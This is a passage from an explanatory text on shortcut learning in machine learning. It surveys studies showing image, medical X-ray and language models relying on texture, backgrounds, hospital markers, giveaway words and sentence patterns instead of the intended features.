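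Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They took 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories and showed altered versions to 20 people and a range of networks. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disturb its overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

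| | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict experiment may have made this look like a texture bias. The BagNet results fit this conclusion, since the patches were large enough to contain an eye or a beak.

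The table's comparison between cues is uneven because, by the researchers' own measures, the filter left about half the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, which could disrupt a network independently of the loss of shape. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable because both saw the same pictures. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the older ResNet-50 lost about 20%. Such a network can therefore recognize most objects without much texture, but it depends on texture more than people do.

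With newer training, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its original accuracy on pictures with broken local shapes, up from 28%. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, because modern training often blanks out patches of an image, which resembles shuffling them. Two later designs, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, did not improve, keeping only 24% and 22% of their accuracy in the same test.

Whether texture is a surface cue depends on the task. Networks relied more on texture in satellite images than in ordinary photographs when Burgert and colleagues applied the method to both. Surface patterns largely define fields and residential areas, so texture may be a core feature there. Colour mattered more in several medical datasets, including images of blood cells and skin, where it can help with diagnosis.

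CLIP and some of the other networks that came closest to people in this experiment are vision transformers, which compare patches from across the whole image instead of relying on local filters. Such networks can still learn shortcuts from other training data. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted cues in training images and then tested networks with and without the cues. They report that vision transformers made almost no use of the real features when a planted cue was available, especially transformers with no information about where each patch came from. CNNs trained with small steps were somewhat less susceptible to the cues.

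### Backgrounds

The cow on the beach was a single example, but Beery and colleagues also ran a large test of whether networks recognize animals in new places. They used camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The camera does not move, so the background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the view. The dataset contained 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a CNN on images from ten of the locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine locations that were not in the training data.

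The network misclassified 19% of the animals at familiar locations and 41% at new ones. The species were the same and their proportions were similar, so the change of location is the most likely cause. When the researchers cropped every picture to a box around the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%, roughly halving the gap between familiar and new locations. Some ground and vegetation remained inside the box, and background is not the only thing that changes with location. Lighting, camera angles and equipment can differ too.

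Researchers are still working on recognition in new places. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a model for animal pictures that is meant to work across regions, and its tests combine these American images with others from the African savanna.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other scenes to isolate the effect of the background. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, classified about 40% to 50% of the pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

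This shows that backgrounds carry information, but not that a network uses it when the object is visible. To test whether one does, Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds to make two sets of pictures. In one set, each background came from another picture of the object's own class. In the other, it came from a picture of a random class. Pasting leaves visible traces in both sets, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

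A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had an accuracy of 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with random ones. Cutting and pasting therefore lowered accuracy by 14 points even when the new background suited the object, and making the background uninformative lowered it by another 6. A ResNet-50 trained on only the nine classes lost 14 points when random backgrounds replaced those from the same class. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why the network trained on all of ImageNet depended less on backgrounds. Training on more detailed categories reduced the dependence slightly, and training on more pictures made no noticeable difference.

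The effect was much larger when the researchers chose backgrounds to cause errors. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case over a large pool of scenes, and no single background caused errors on that many objects. The most effective insect background made a network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

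Xiao and colleagues also estimate that their standard network needed the background to classify 35% of the pictures. They counted a picture when the network classified the original correctly but failed on the version with a random background. Some of those failures must have come from pasting the object onto a new background, so 35% is probably too high.

Training on pictures with random backgrounds made classifiers depend less on the background. It raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but somewhat lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was misleading, even without this special training.

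### Confident answers from a tenth of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, approached the same problem by asking how little of a picture a network needs. They looked for a small set of pixels $S$ that satisfies

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau,$$

where $x_S$ is the image with all other pixels masked, $f_c$ is the probability that the network gives to its original answer $c$, and $\tau$ is a chosen level of confidence. The search starts with the whole image and repeatedly masks the pixels whose loss seems to matter least.

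Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, needed on average 9% of an image's pixels to classify it with 90% confidence. These pixels often lay near the border of the picture, away from the object. The network could recognize a pizza from the plate and table, a giant panda from bamboo, and a traffic light from patches of sky. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for when a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that have no obvious meaning for people.

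Carter and colleagues found the same problem in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. One network scored 92.5% both on full images and on versions with only 5% of the pixels left. Four people who tried to classify such versions were right 19% of the time. New networks trained and tested only on the reduced images also scored about 92%, so Carter and colleagues conclude that the remaining pixels contain real statistical patterns. That conclusion needs some caution because a trained network had selected the pixels to support its own answer, and the pattern of which pixels remained could itself reveal that answer.

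The method can show that a set of pixels is enough for a confident answer, but the network may also use the object when it is visible. Where these pixels lie also depends partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the faster search used for ImageNet found sets concentrated at the edges, while the slower one mostly found other sets that worked equally well. The network may therefore not need the border pixels, even though they are sufficient.

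Even so, the method reveals a risk that a test score would not. Different networks relied on different patterns. A second network with the same design and training data correctly classified only 26% of the reduced images from the first. Randomly blanking out pixels during training and testing made networks need more of each image. It also raised accuracy on noisy and blurred versions of CIFAR-10 by about six points, but slightly lowered accuracy on clean images.

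### When a background is evidence

It can be legitimate for a classifier to use the background. People use the surrounding scene too, and Xiao and colleagues point out that doing so may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. A grey shape on a lake is more likely to be a boat than a truck, so a classifier that ignored the water would make avoidable mistakes.

As with the cows and camels, whether a classifier should rely on the background depends partly on whether the association will hold where people use it. At each of Beery and colleagues' camera locations, some species were much more common than others. Biologists who keep using the same cameras could get better counts from a network that takes the location into account. The same network would be poor at detecting a species that has moved into a new area, because it would tend to reject pictures of that species there.

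Whether a network's use of context is helpful also depends on what the user already knows. A person who combines the network's answer with their own knowledge of the location will count the location twice if the network has already used it. This matters especially in medicine, where doctors usually want a scan to add to what they already know about the patient and the hospital.

### From hospital to image to label

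The source tag on the horse photographs was a mark of origin, a trace of where a picture came from. Hospitals leave many such traces on X-rays because they use different scanners, position patients differently, and put different left and right markers on the image.

The pneumonia classifier in the opening section had learned to use such traces. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) described it in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A CNN trained to identify where an X-ray came from correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of these two hospitals.

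The effect of this difference follows from Bayes' rule. If the disease looks the same in both hospitals, then

$$\text{odds of pneumonia} = \text{odds at that hospital} \times \frac{P(\text{lungs} \mid \text{pneumonia})}{P(\text{lungs} \mid \text{no pneumonia})}.$$

The odds were about 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH. For two X-rays with identical lungs, the most accurate prediction would therefore give the one from Mount Sinai about 43 times the odds of the other. Using the mark of origin improves accuracy within these two hospitals, but it also carries any difference in how they labelled their X-rays into the predictions. Two different computer programs had extracted these labels from doctors' reports.

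Zech and colleagues measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Ranking X-rays only by hospital gives an AUC of about $(0.91 + 0.80)/2 \approx 0.86$, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other X-rays. Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

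Their actual network, trained on both hospitals, reached an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of new X-rays from the two. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Knowing the hospital cannot help rank patients within it, so much of the higher score on the mixture came from telling the hospitals apart. In Indiana the AUC was 0.815, close to the figure for Mount Sinai alone. The network had therefore not become worse at reading lungs when it moved, and the mixed test had overstated its ability.

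A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network performed consistently in Indiana. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network scored higher on X-rays from the two training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise.

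### Detecting COVID-19

The link between source and label was even stronger in early classifiers for COVID-19. Many research groups took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so every systematic difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design with 408 X-rays of infected patients, mainly from scientific publications, and 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. The resulting networks performed well on new images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

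DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem, so excess complexity was not the cause. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the published X-rays might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels were based on laboratory tests.

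They then changed the suspected cues directly. Swapping the left-right markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's moved the network's predictions towards the label each marker usually appeared with. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image, where it tended to be in infected patients' X-rays, also raised the predicted odds of disease. These tests are stronger evidence than the drop in performance because they show that a particular cue affects the output.

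A test at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut. Networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both the original and the Spanish data. If infected patients are more often men in both places, a network that uses sex will seem to generalize. The networks' reliance on patient positioning carried over in this way. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. They inferred this, rather than measuring it directly, by adding an unmeasured share of the remaining performance to the half that was lost.

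When the researchers trained networks on the Spanish data, performance again fell on X-rays from elsewhere, even though all the training images came from one region. The uninfected patients in that data came from a single hospital, the infected ones came from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

### Refried beans and newer medical models

Sometimes a prediction is so implausible that a shortcut is the only reasonable explanation. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts how Hill and colleagues trained a CNN to predict, with moderate accuracy, whether patients avoided eating refried beans from X-rays of their knees. Heat maps appeared to show which parts of the knee mattered. A knee doesn't show whether someone avoids beans, but an X-ray may reveal the clinic, the equipment or the patient's sex, and eating habits can differ with any of these. A network that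 predicts a real disease could use the same shortcuts, and its moderate accuracy would arouse no suspicion.

The concern now extends to foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, is meant to address the risk that a shortcut in such a model will pass into every tool built on it. One documented shortcut is to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, instead of the collapse itself. A network that does this is least useful for patients who have not yet been treated. Researchers have also recovered demographic information from the internal representations of radiology models, so it is available to tools built on those models, though a tool may not use it.

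*RoentMod* describes a model that automates the kind of test DeGrave and colleagues carried out by hand. It makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays so that researchers can find and correct shortcuts in other models. Changing one thing at a time is difficult. DeGrave and colleagues also used an image generator to make X-rays of uninfected patients resemble those of infected ones, and it altered the lungs, the markers and the image borders together. The classifiers' outputs reliably changed, but only the separate marker swaps could show that the markers had contributed.

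## Language models: giveaway words, word overlap and sentence patterns

People who write training examples leave traces in the text, much as hospitals leave traces on X-rays. Some of the clearest early cases come from natural language inference, a task in which a model classifies how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. The same hypothesis can follow from one premise and contradict another, so the answer depends on context, and a model that ignores the premise isn't doing the task even if it scores well.

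### Giveaway words

Researchers built SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, by showing paid online workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed hypothesis was that there were at least three people on the dock, the neutral one was that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she was not taking money for any of them. A worker can write such sentences quickly by making a detail vaguer, adding a purpose or inserting a "not".

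Workers used these recipes so often that single words predicted the label. "Nobody", "never" and "nothing" pointed to contradiction, "animal" and "outdoors" to entailment, and "because" and "favorite" to neutral. Even "cat" pointed to contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many premises described photographs of dogs. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which paired a sample premise about two dogs running through a field with a hypothesis about animals outdoors. Length was also a cue in SNLI, where about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

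Gururangan and colleagues measured the combined effect by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, it chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test examples. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, the classifier scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and did better than always choosing the most common label on six.

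A hypothesis-only test shows that the data contain the cue, but not that a model uses it when it can also see the premise. Likewise, a network's ability to classify bare backgrounds did not show that it ignored the object. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test examples into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on giveaway words. The gap fits that conclusion, but hard examples may be hard for other reasons too. The 72.7% score is also far higher than a model could get from those words alone, so the full models were clearly using information from the premise.

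Deleting the easy examples would not solve the problem, because if researchers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would become a cue for the other two classes. The individual examples are also correct. A dog is an animal, for instance, and a model needs examples of that kind. The problem is how often each cue appears with each label, so Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the labels.

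*Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a dataset built in three rounds to be more difficult. RoBERTa, a model trained on these data, scored 43.3% on the second round and 43.0% on the third, while versions that saw only the hypothesis scored 42.6% and 41.5%. A full model can match a hypothesis-only model either because it ignores the premise or because it cannot infer what the premise implies. *Adversarial NLI* favours the second explanation, since RoBERTa scored about 86% on MultiNLI with the same training data.

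### Word overlap

Some cues lie in the relation between the two sentences, so a hypothesis-only test cannot detect them. The quickest way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned this pattern as a rule. They built a test set called HANS around three versions of the rule, each a special case of the one above it in the table.

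| Rule: the premise entails | Premise | Wrongly "entailed" hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete phrase or clause in it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

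Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage these rules. Among its training examples, 2,158 support the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a separate shortcut for negation and keep the overlap rule.

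McCoy and colleagues filled sentence templates with interchangeable nouns and verbs to make 30,000 test pairs. The rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers tested four models, including BERT, a 2018 model that first learned from a large body of general text (its pretraining) and then from MultiNLI's labelled examples (its fine-tuning). BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS it labelled almost every pair "entailment", so its accuracy was nearly perfect where the rule worked and far below the 50% expected by chance where the rule failed.

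BERT's accuracy varied with the type of sentence pair. It got 39% right on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped who did what to whom. Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly labelled "The doctor resigned" as not implied 49% of the time, but it always wrongly labelled "The lawyer danced" as implied.

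People also find these sentences tricky. Online workers answered 76% correctly and linguists 97%. But the workers did about equally well on both halves of the test, so their mistakes did not come from the overlap rules.

BERT probably had the information it needed. Earlier research had shown that it could make verbs agree with their subjects, which takes some ability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blame the training examples more than the model's design. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, BERT did very well on HANS, and its score on the ordinary test did not fall.

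Some of that improvement carried over to sentence types left out of the extra training. In other cases, BERT seems to have swapped one shortcut for another. It scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail their hypotheses, probably because all the passive examples added to its training were non-entailments. A related fix is to edit individual training texts slightly so that their labels change.

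### The word "not" in arguments

One test of argument comprehension gives the model a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate assumptions. The model must choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

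BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that it could know enough about search engines and monopolies to do this, and looked for giveaway words. They defined a cue's productivity as

$$\pi_k = \frac{\text{questions where the option containing } k \text{ is right}}{\text{questions where exactly one option contains } k},$$

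and its coverage as the share of all questions where exactly one option contains it. Across the dataset, "not" had a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%.

BERT reached 71% when it saw only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason. Adding the reason raised its best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add both gains to the 71% to account for the full 77%.

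"Not" alone cannot explain all of this. Its productivity in the test set was 52%, so choosing the option with "not" and guessing otherwise would score about 51.5%. BERT must have combined many weaker cues. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied less on the strongest cue word than simpler models did, which suggests that a stronger learner may use shortcuts that are harder to spot.

Their decisive test kept the word "not" but made it useless as a cue. They added a copy of each question with the claim reversed, so that the wrong assumption became the right one. For instance, the reversed claim "Google is a harmful monopoly" needs the assumption that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every word now appeared equally often in right and wrong options. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average to 50%.

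Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The evidence for this is about as strong as such evidence gets for BERT trained on this dataset of 1,210 examples, but it doesn't show that BERT could not have learned the task from better data.

These results are dated, though the methods remain more useful than the scores. Researchers fine-tuned the models on one narrow dataset at a time, whereas people now give written instructions to much larger models with far broader training.

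### From a suspicious word to a verified cue

All three studies began with a person who suspected a particular cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues and then checks whether a trained model depends on them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a one-line program that returns true or false. One program checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation, and another checks whether the two sentences share more than half their words. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate portions of the data. On MultiNLI, 10 of the 625 proposed patterns remained.

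The next step screens the trained model. Suppose that cue $b$ goes with label $k$. The informative examples contain the cue but have a different correct label, so Ravuru and Srivastava compute

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = k \mid b \text{ present},\ y \neq k)$$

and compare it with the rate at which the model predicts $k$ when the cue is absent. A model that leans on negation will say "contradiction" too often in the first group. Examples with negations may also differ in other ways, however, so passing this screen only makes a cue suspect.

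The last step changes the text. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrites an example to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the sentences. In the bamboo example, "The woman is giving her sticks away" would still contradict the premise without using "not". The cue's program confirms that the cue has gone, and a second language model checks that the right label has not changed. With $x'$ for the rewritten example, the effect is

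$$\Delta p = p(k \mid x') - p(k \mid x).$$

A reliably negative value means that removing the cue made the model less confident in the label that goes with it.

All ten cues passed the screen. The rewriting test confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, which has a similar design but stronger pretraining. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

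Neither model was confirmed to use the cue with the strongest statistical link to its label, which was "always", "all" or "every" in the premise combined with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a model need not learn to rely on a strong correlation in its data. The principle is right, but this example is weak evidence for it. The measured drop was 7.4 points, similar to that of some confirmed cues, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish the effect.

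Film reviews served as a control because words such as "worst" both predict a negative review and help make it negative. Ravuru and Srivastava's rewriting test changed the wording of reviews but kept the sentiment, and BERT's answers hardly changed for any of the sentiment words they could test.

A rewrite can never hold everything else fixed, and when several cues occur together the method usually removes them all at once, so $\Delta p$ can overstate what each one contributes. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept their label. The method also misses cues, such as topic or style, that do not fit into a short program.

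### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Because large language models answer questions on almost any topic, they can also learn to associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with its topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If training questions about geography usually share one sequence, a model might learn to respond to that sequence by naming a country, whatever the words mean. In the paper's example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but makes no sense.

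The researchers deliberately created the correlation to see whether models would learn it. They took facts about places, people, organizations and creative works from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, worded to give no hint of the topic. Statements linking a place to its country, for instance, joined the two names with "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They fine-tuned models from the open OLMo-2 family on 21,606 such statements, then asked the models for the missing name in five versions of each pattern.

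The table shows the accuracy of the smallest model, which has one billion adjustable numbers (1B). The Paris questions are examples of the five versions, but the scores come from the Wikipedia statements. In the last column, each fact appears in a sentence pattern that belonged to another subject area during training.

| Version | Illustration | Own area's pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
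| Original | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The facts are the same in both columns, so the fall from 0.93 to 0.42 is not a loss of knowledge. The model also had not just memorized which names go together, because then the pattern would not have mattered. Replacing key words with their opposites barely lowered its score as long as the pattern stayed the same, so the model made little use of what those words meant.

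In the bottom two rows, random words in the right pattern brought accuracy down to 0.24, and a fluent paraphrase also did badly. The random-word result means that "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is a striking example but not typical of this experiment. Larger models handled paraphrases of the original pattern better. The 13B model scored 0.84 on them, but its accuracy still fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the pattern came from another area.

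This is good evidence that a model can learn such a correlation when it is perfect in the fine-tuning data. It is less clear whether models learn one in ordinary training. Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on the question formats of FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. On a sentiment task with synonyms substituted, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on familiar formats and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

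Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data, and Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

The method of sorting formats also weakens this part. A combination of question and format counted as familiar if the model had answered the original version correctly. Selecting a model's successes and then testing close variants of them will produce a gap for almost any model, whether or not it links pattern to subject. The samples may also have been small, since GPT-4o-mini's four scores on familiar sentiment formats are all multiples of one eighth.

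### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post said to walk. The short distance is the obvious cue, but the unstated constraint is that the car has to be there.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even a correct answer is weak evidence that a model has used the relevant facts. It may answer "drive" because it has taken into account that the car must be there, or because that is its usual answer to such questions. Asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card distinguishes the two, because then walking is fine. Pfungst used the same method, changing one condition and checking whether the answer changed accordingly.

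They first measured seven models whose internal probabilities are open to inspection. For distances $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, they computed the preference for walking, $s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop. A model that understood the constraint would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, giving a roughly flat curve below zero. All seven instead followed something close to

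$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a negative number that varies from model to model. The need for the car counted as one more consideration to add to the distance. Six models recommended walking until the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer at every distance, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, even for coffee ten metres away.

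Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by a small edit, such as carrying a couch or carrying a lamp. In the "active" version the constraint applies, and in the "removed" version it does not. With $p_A$ and $p_R$ for how often a model chooses the constrained action (such as driving) in each version, they define

$$\text{selectivity} = p_A - p_R.$$

A model that always outputs "drive" gets a perfect $p_A$ and a selectivity of zero. The table shows results for five of the ten models tested and for the people who checked the scenarios.

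| | Constraint applies ($p_A$) | Constraint removed ($p_R$) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models under the usual scoring, which counts only the first column, but fourth on selectivity. All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one, although the question became famous because models missed a real one.

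The original fault remains in one kind of scenario, where an object has to be at the destination. The models chose correctly in 73% of these cases, compared with at least 92% for other constraints. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive in only 46% of answers on average.

Telling four of the models to think step by step made no measurable difference to selectivity. Another prompt asked the same four models to imagine that the key resource was missing. This raised the share of DeepSeek R1's answers that applied absent constraints from 12% to about 43%. Automatic grading was vulnerable to the same error. When the constraint did not apply, a language model that had been given the constraint a scenario was about marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong.

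The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the models, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which most of their raters agreed. The models also had to pick one of two options, while in conversation they could explain or ask questions. The results are from July 2026 and may not hold for newer models. They are still more informative than a count of viral failures, because paired scenarios show when a model defaults to the cautious answer, which would be marked correct on a single question.

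### Changed wording and believable conclusions

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) is an earlier and better-known test of this type for arithmetic. Li and colleagues group it with tests that add irrelevant text to problems that are already complete. The idea is that someone who understands a word problem should be able to ignore a statement that doesn't affect the answer.

A model may score lower on a changed problem for several reasons, however. It may have memorized the original, the new version may require harder calculations, or the model may have treated every fact in a school problem as relevant, as a pupil might. Distinguishing these explanations requires new problems of matched difficulty. Scores for models from 2024 also do not establish how later models behave.

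The subject matter of a problem can also influence the answer. The argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but it is invalid because the same reasoning would show that cats are flowers. People accept such arguments more readily when they already believe the conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports the same tendency in models.

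Believability is a surface cue when the task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In everyday life it is often good evidence, because an argument for a false conclusion must have a false premise or an invalid step. A content effect therefore does not mean that a model cannot reason, any more than it does for a person. But a test made only of believable valid arguments and unbelievable invalid ones cannot show whether a model is using logic or prior belief. The test has to vary validity and believability independently, as the pictures of cats with elephant skin did with shape and texture.

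### Larger models and remaining shortcuts

Better pretraining has weakened some of the old shortcuts. After the same fine-tuning on MultiNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT scored about 52% on HANS, little more than a model would get by always answering "entailment", while RoBERTa scored 74%. But RoBERTa still used all three word-overlap cues in the rewriting test.

Another shortcut did not shrink. In a collection of online comments, mentions of groups such as Muslims or Black people correlate with the label "toxic" because abusive comments often target these groups. Ravuru and Srivastava sorted the comments by label and by which of eight groups they mentioned. Worst-group accuracy was 59% for BERT and 56% for RoBERTa.

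These results suggest that scale helps most when the broader training text contradicts the cue. Ordinary writing is full of sentences in which word order changes the meaning, but it may well repeat the association between certain groups and abuse. The OLMo-2 experiment fits this idea, because the fine-tuning data introduced the cue after pretraining and the 13B model learned it as readily as the 1B model. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and results from a handful of models are weak evidence for it.

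Tests of language models can also contain shortcuts. CLadder is a program that generates questions about cause and effect, and researchers have used results on it as evidence that language models can reason about causes. It can produce new questions each time, so models cannot have memorized the answers. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that models could instead learn patterns in the program's questions. One type of question gives two probabilities and asks whether an action will increase the chance of some outcome. Comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough to answer correctly, even when the question includes other probabilities that a proper analysis would need.

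A random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees, got 87% of the questions right using only superficial features of the text. Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what. Without these, the questions have no unique answer under causal theory, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted the probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

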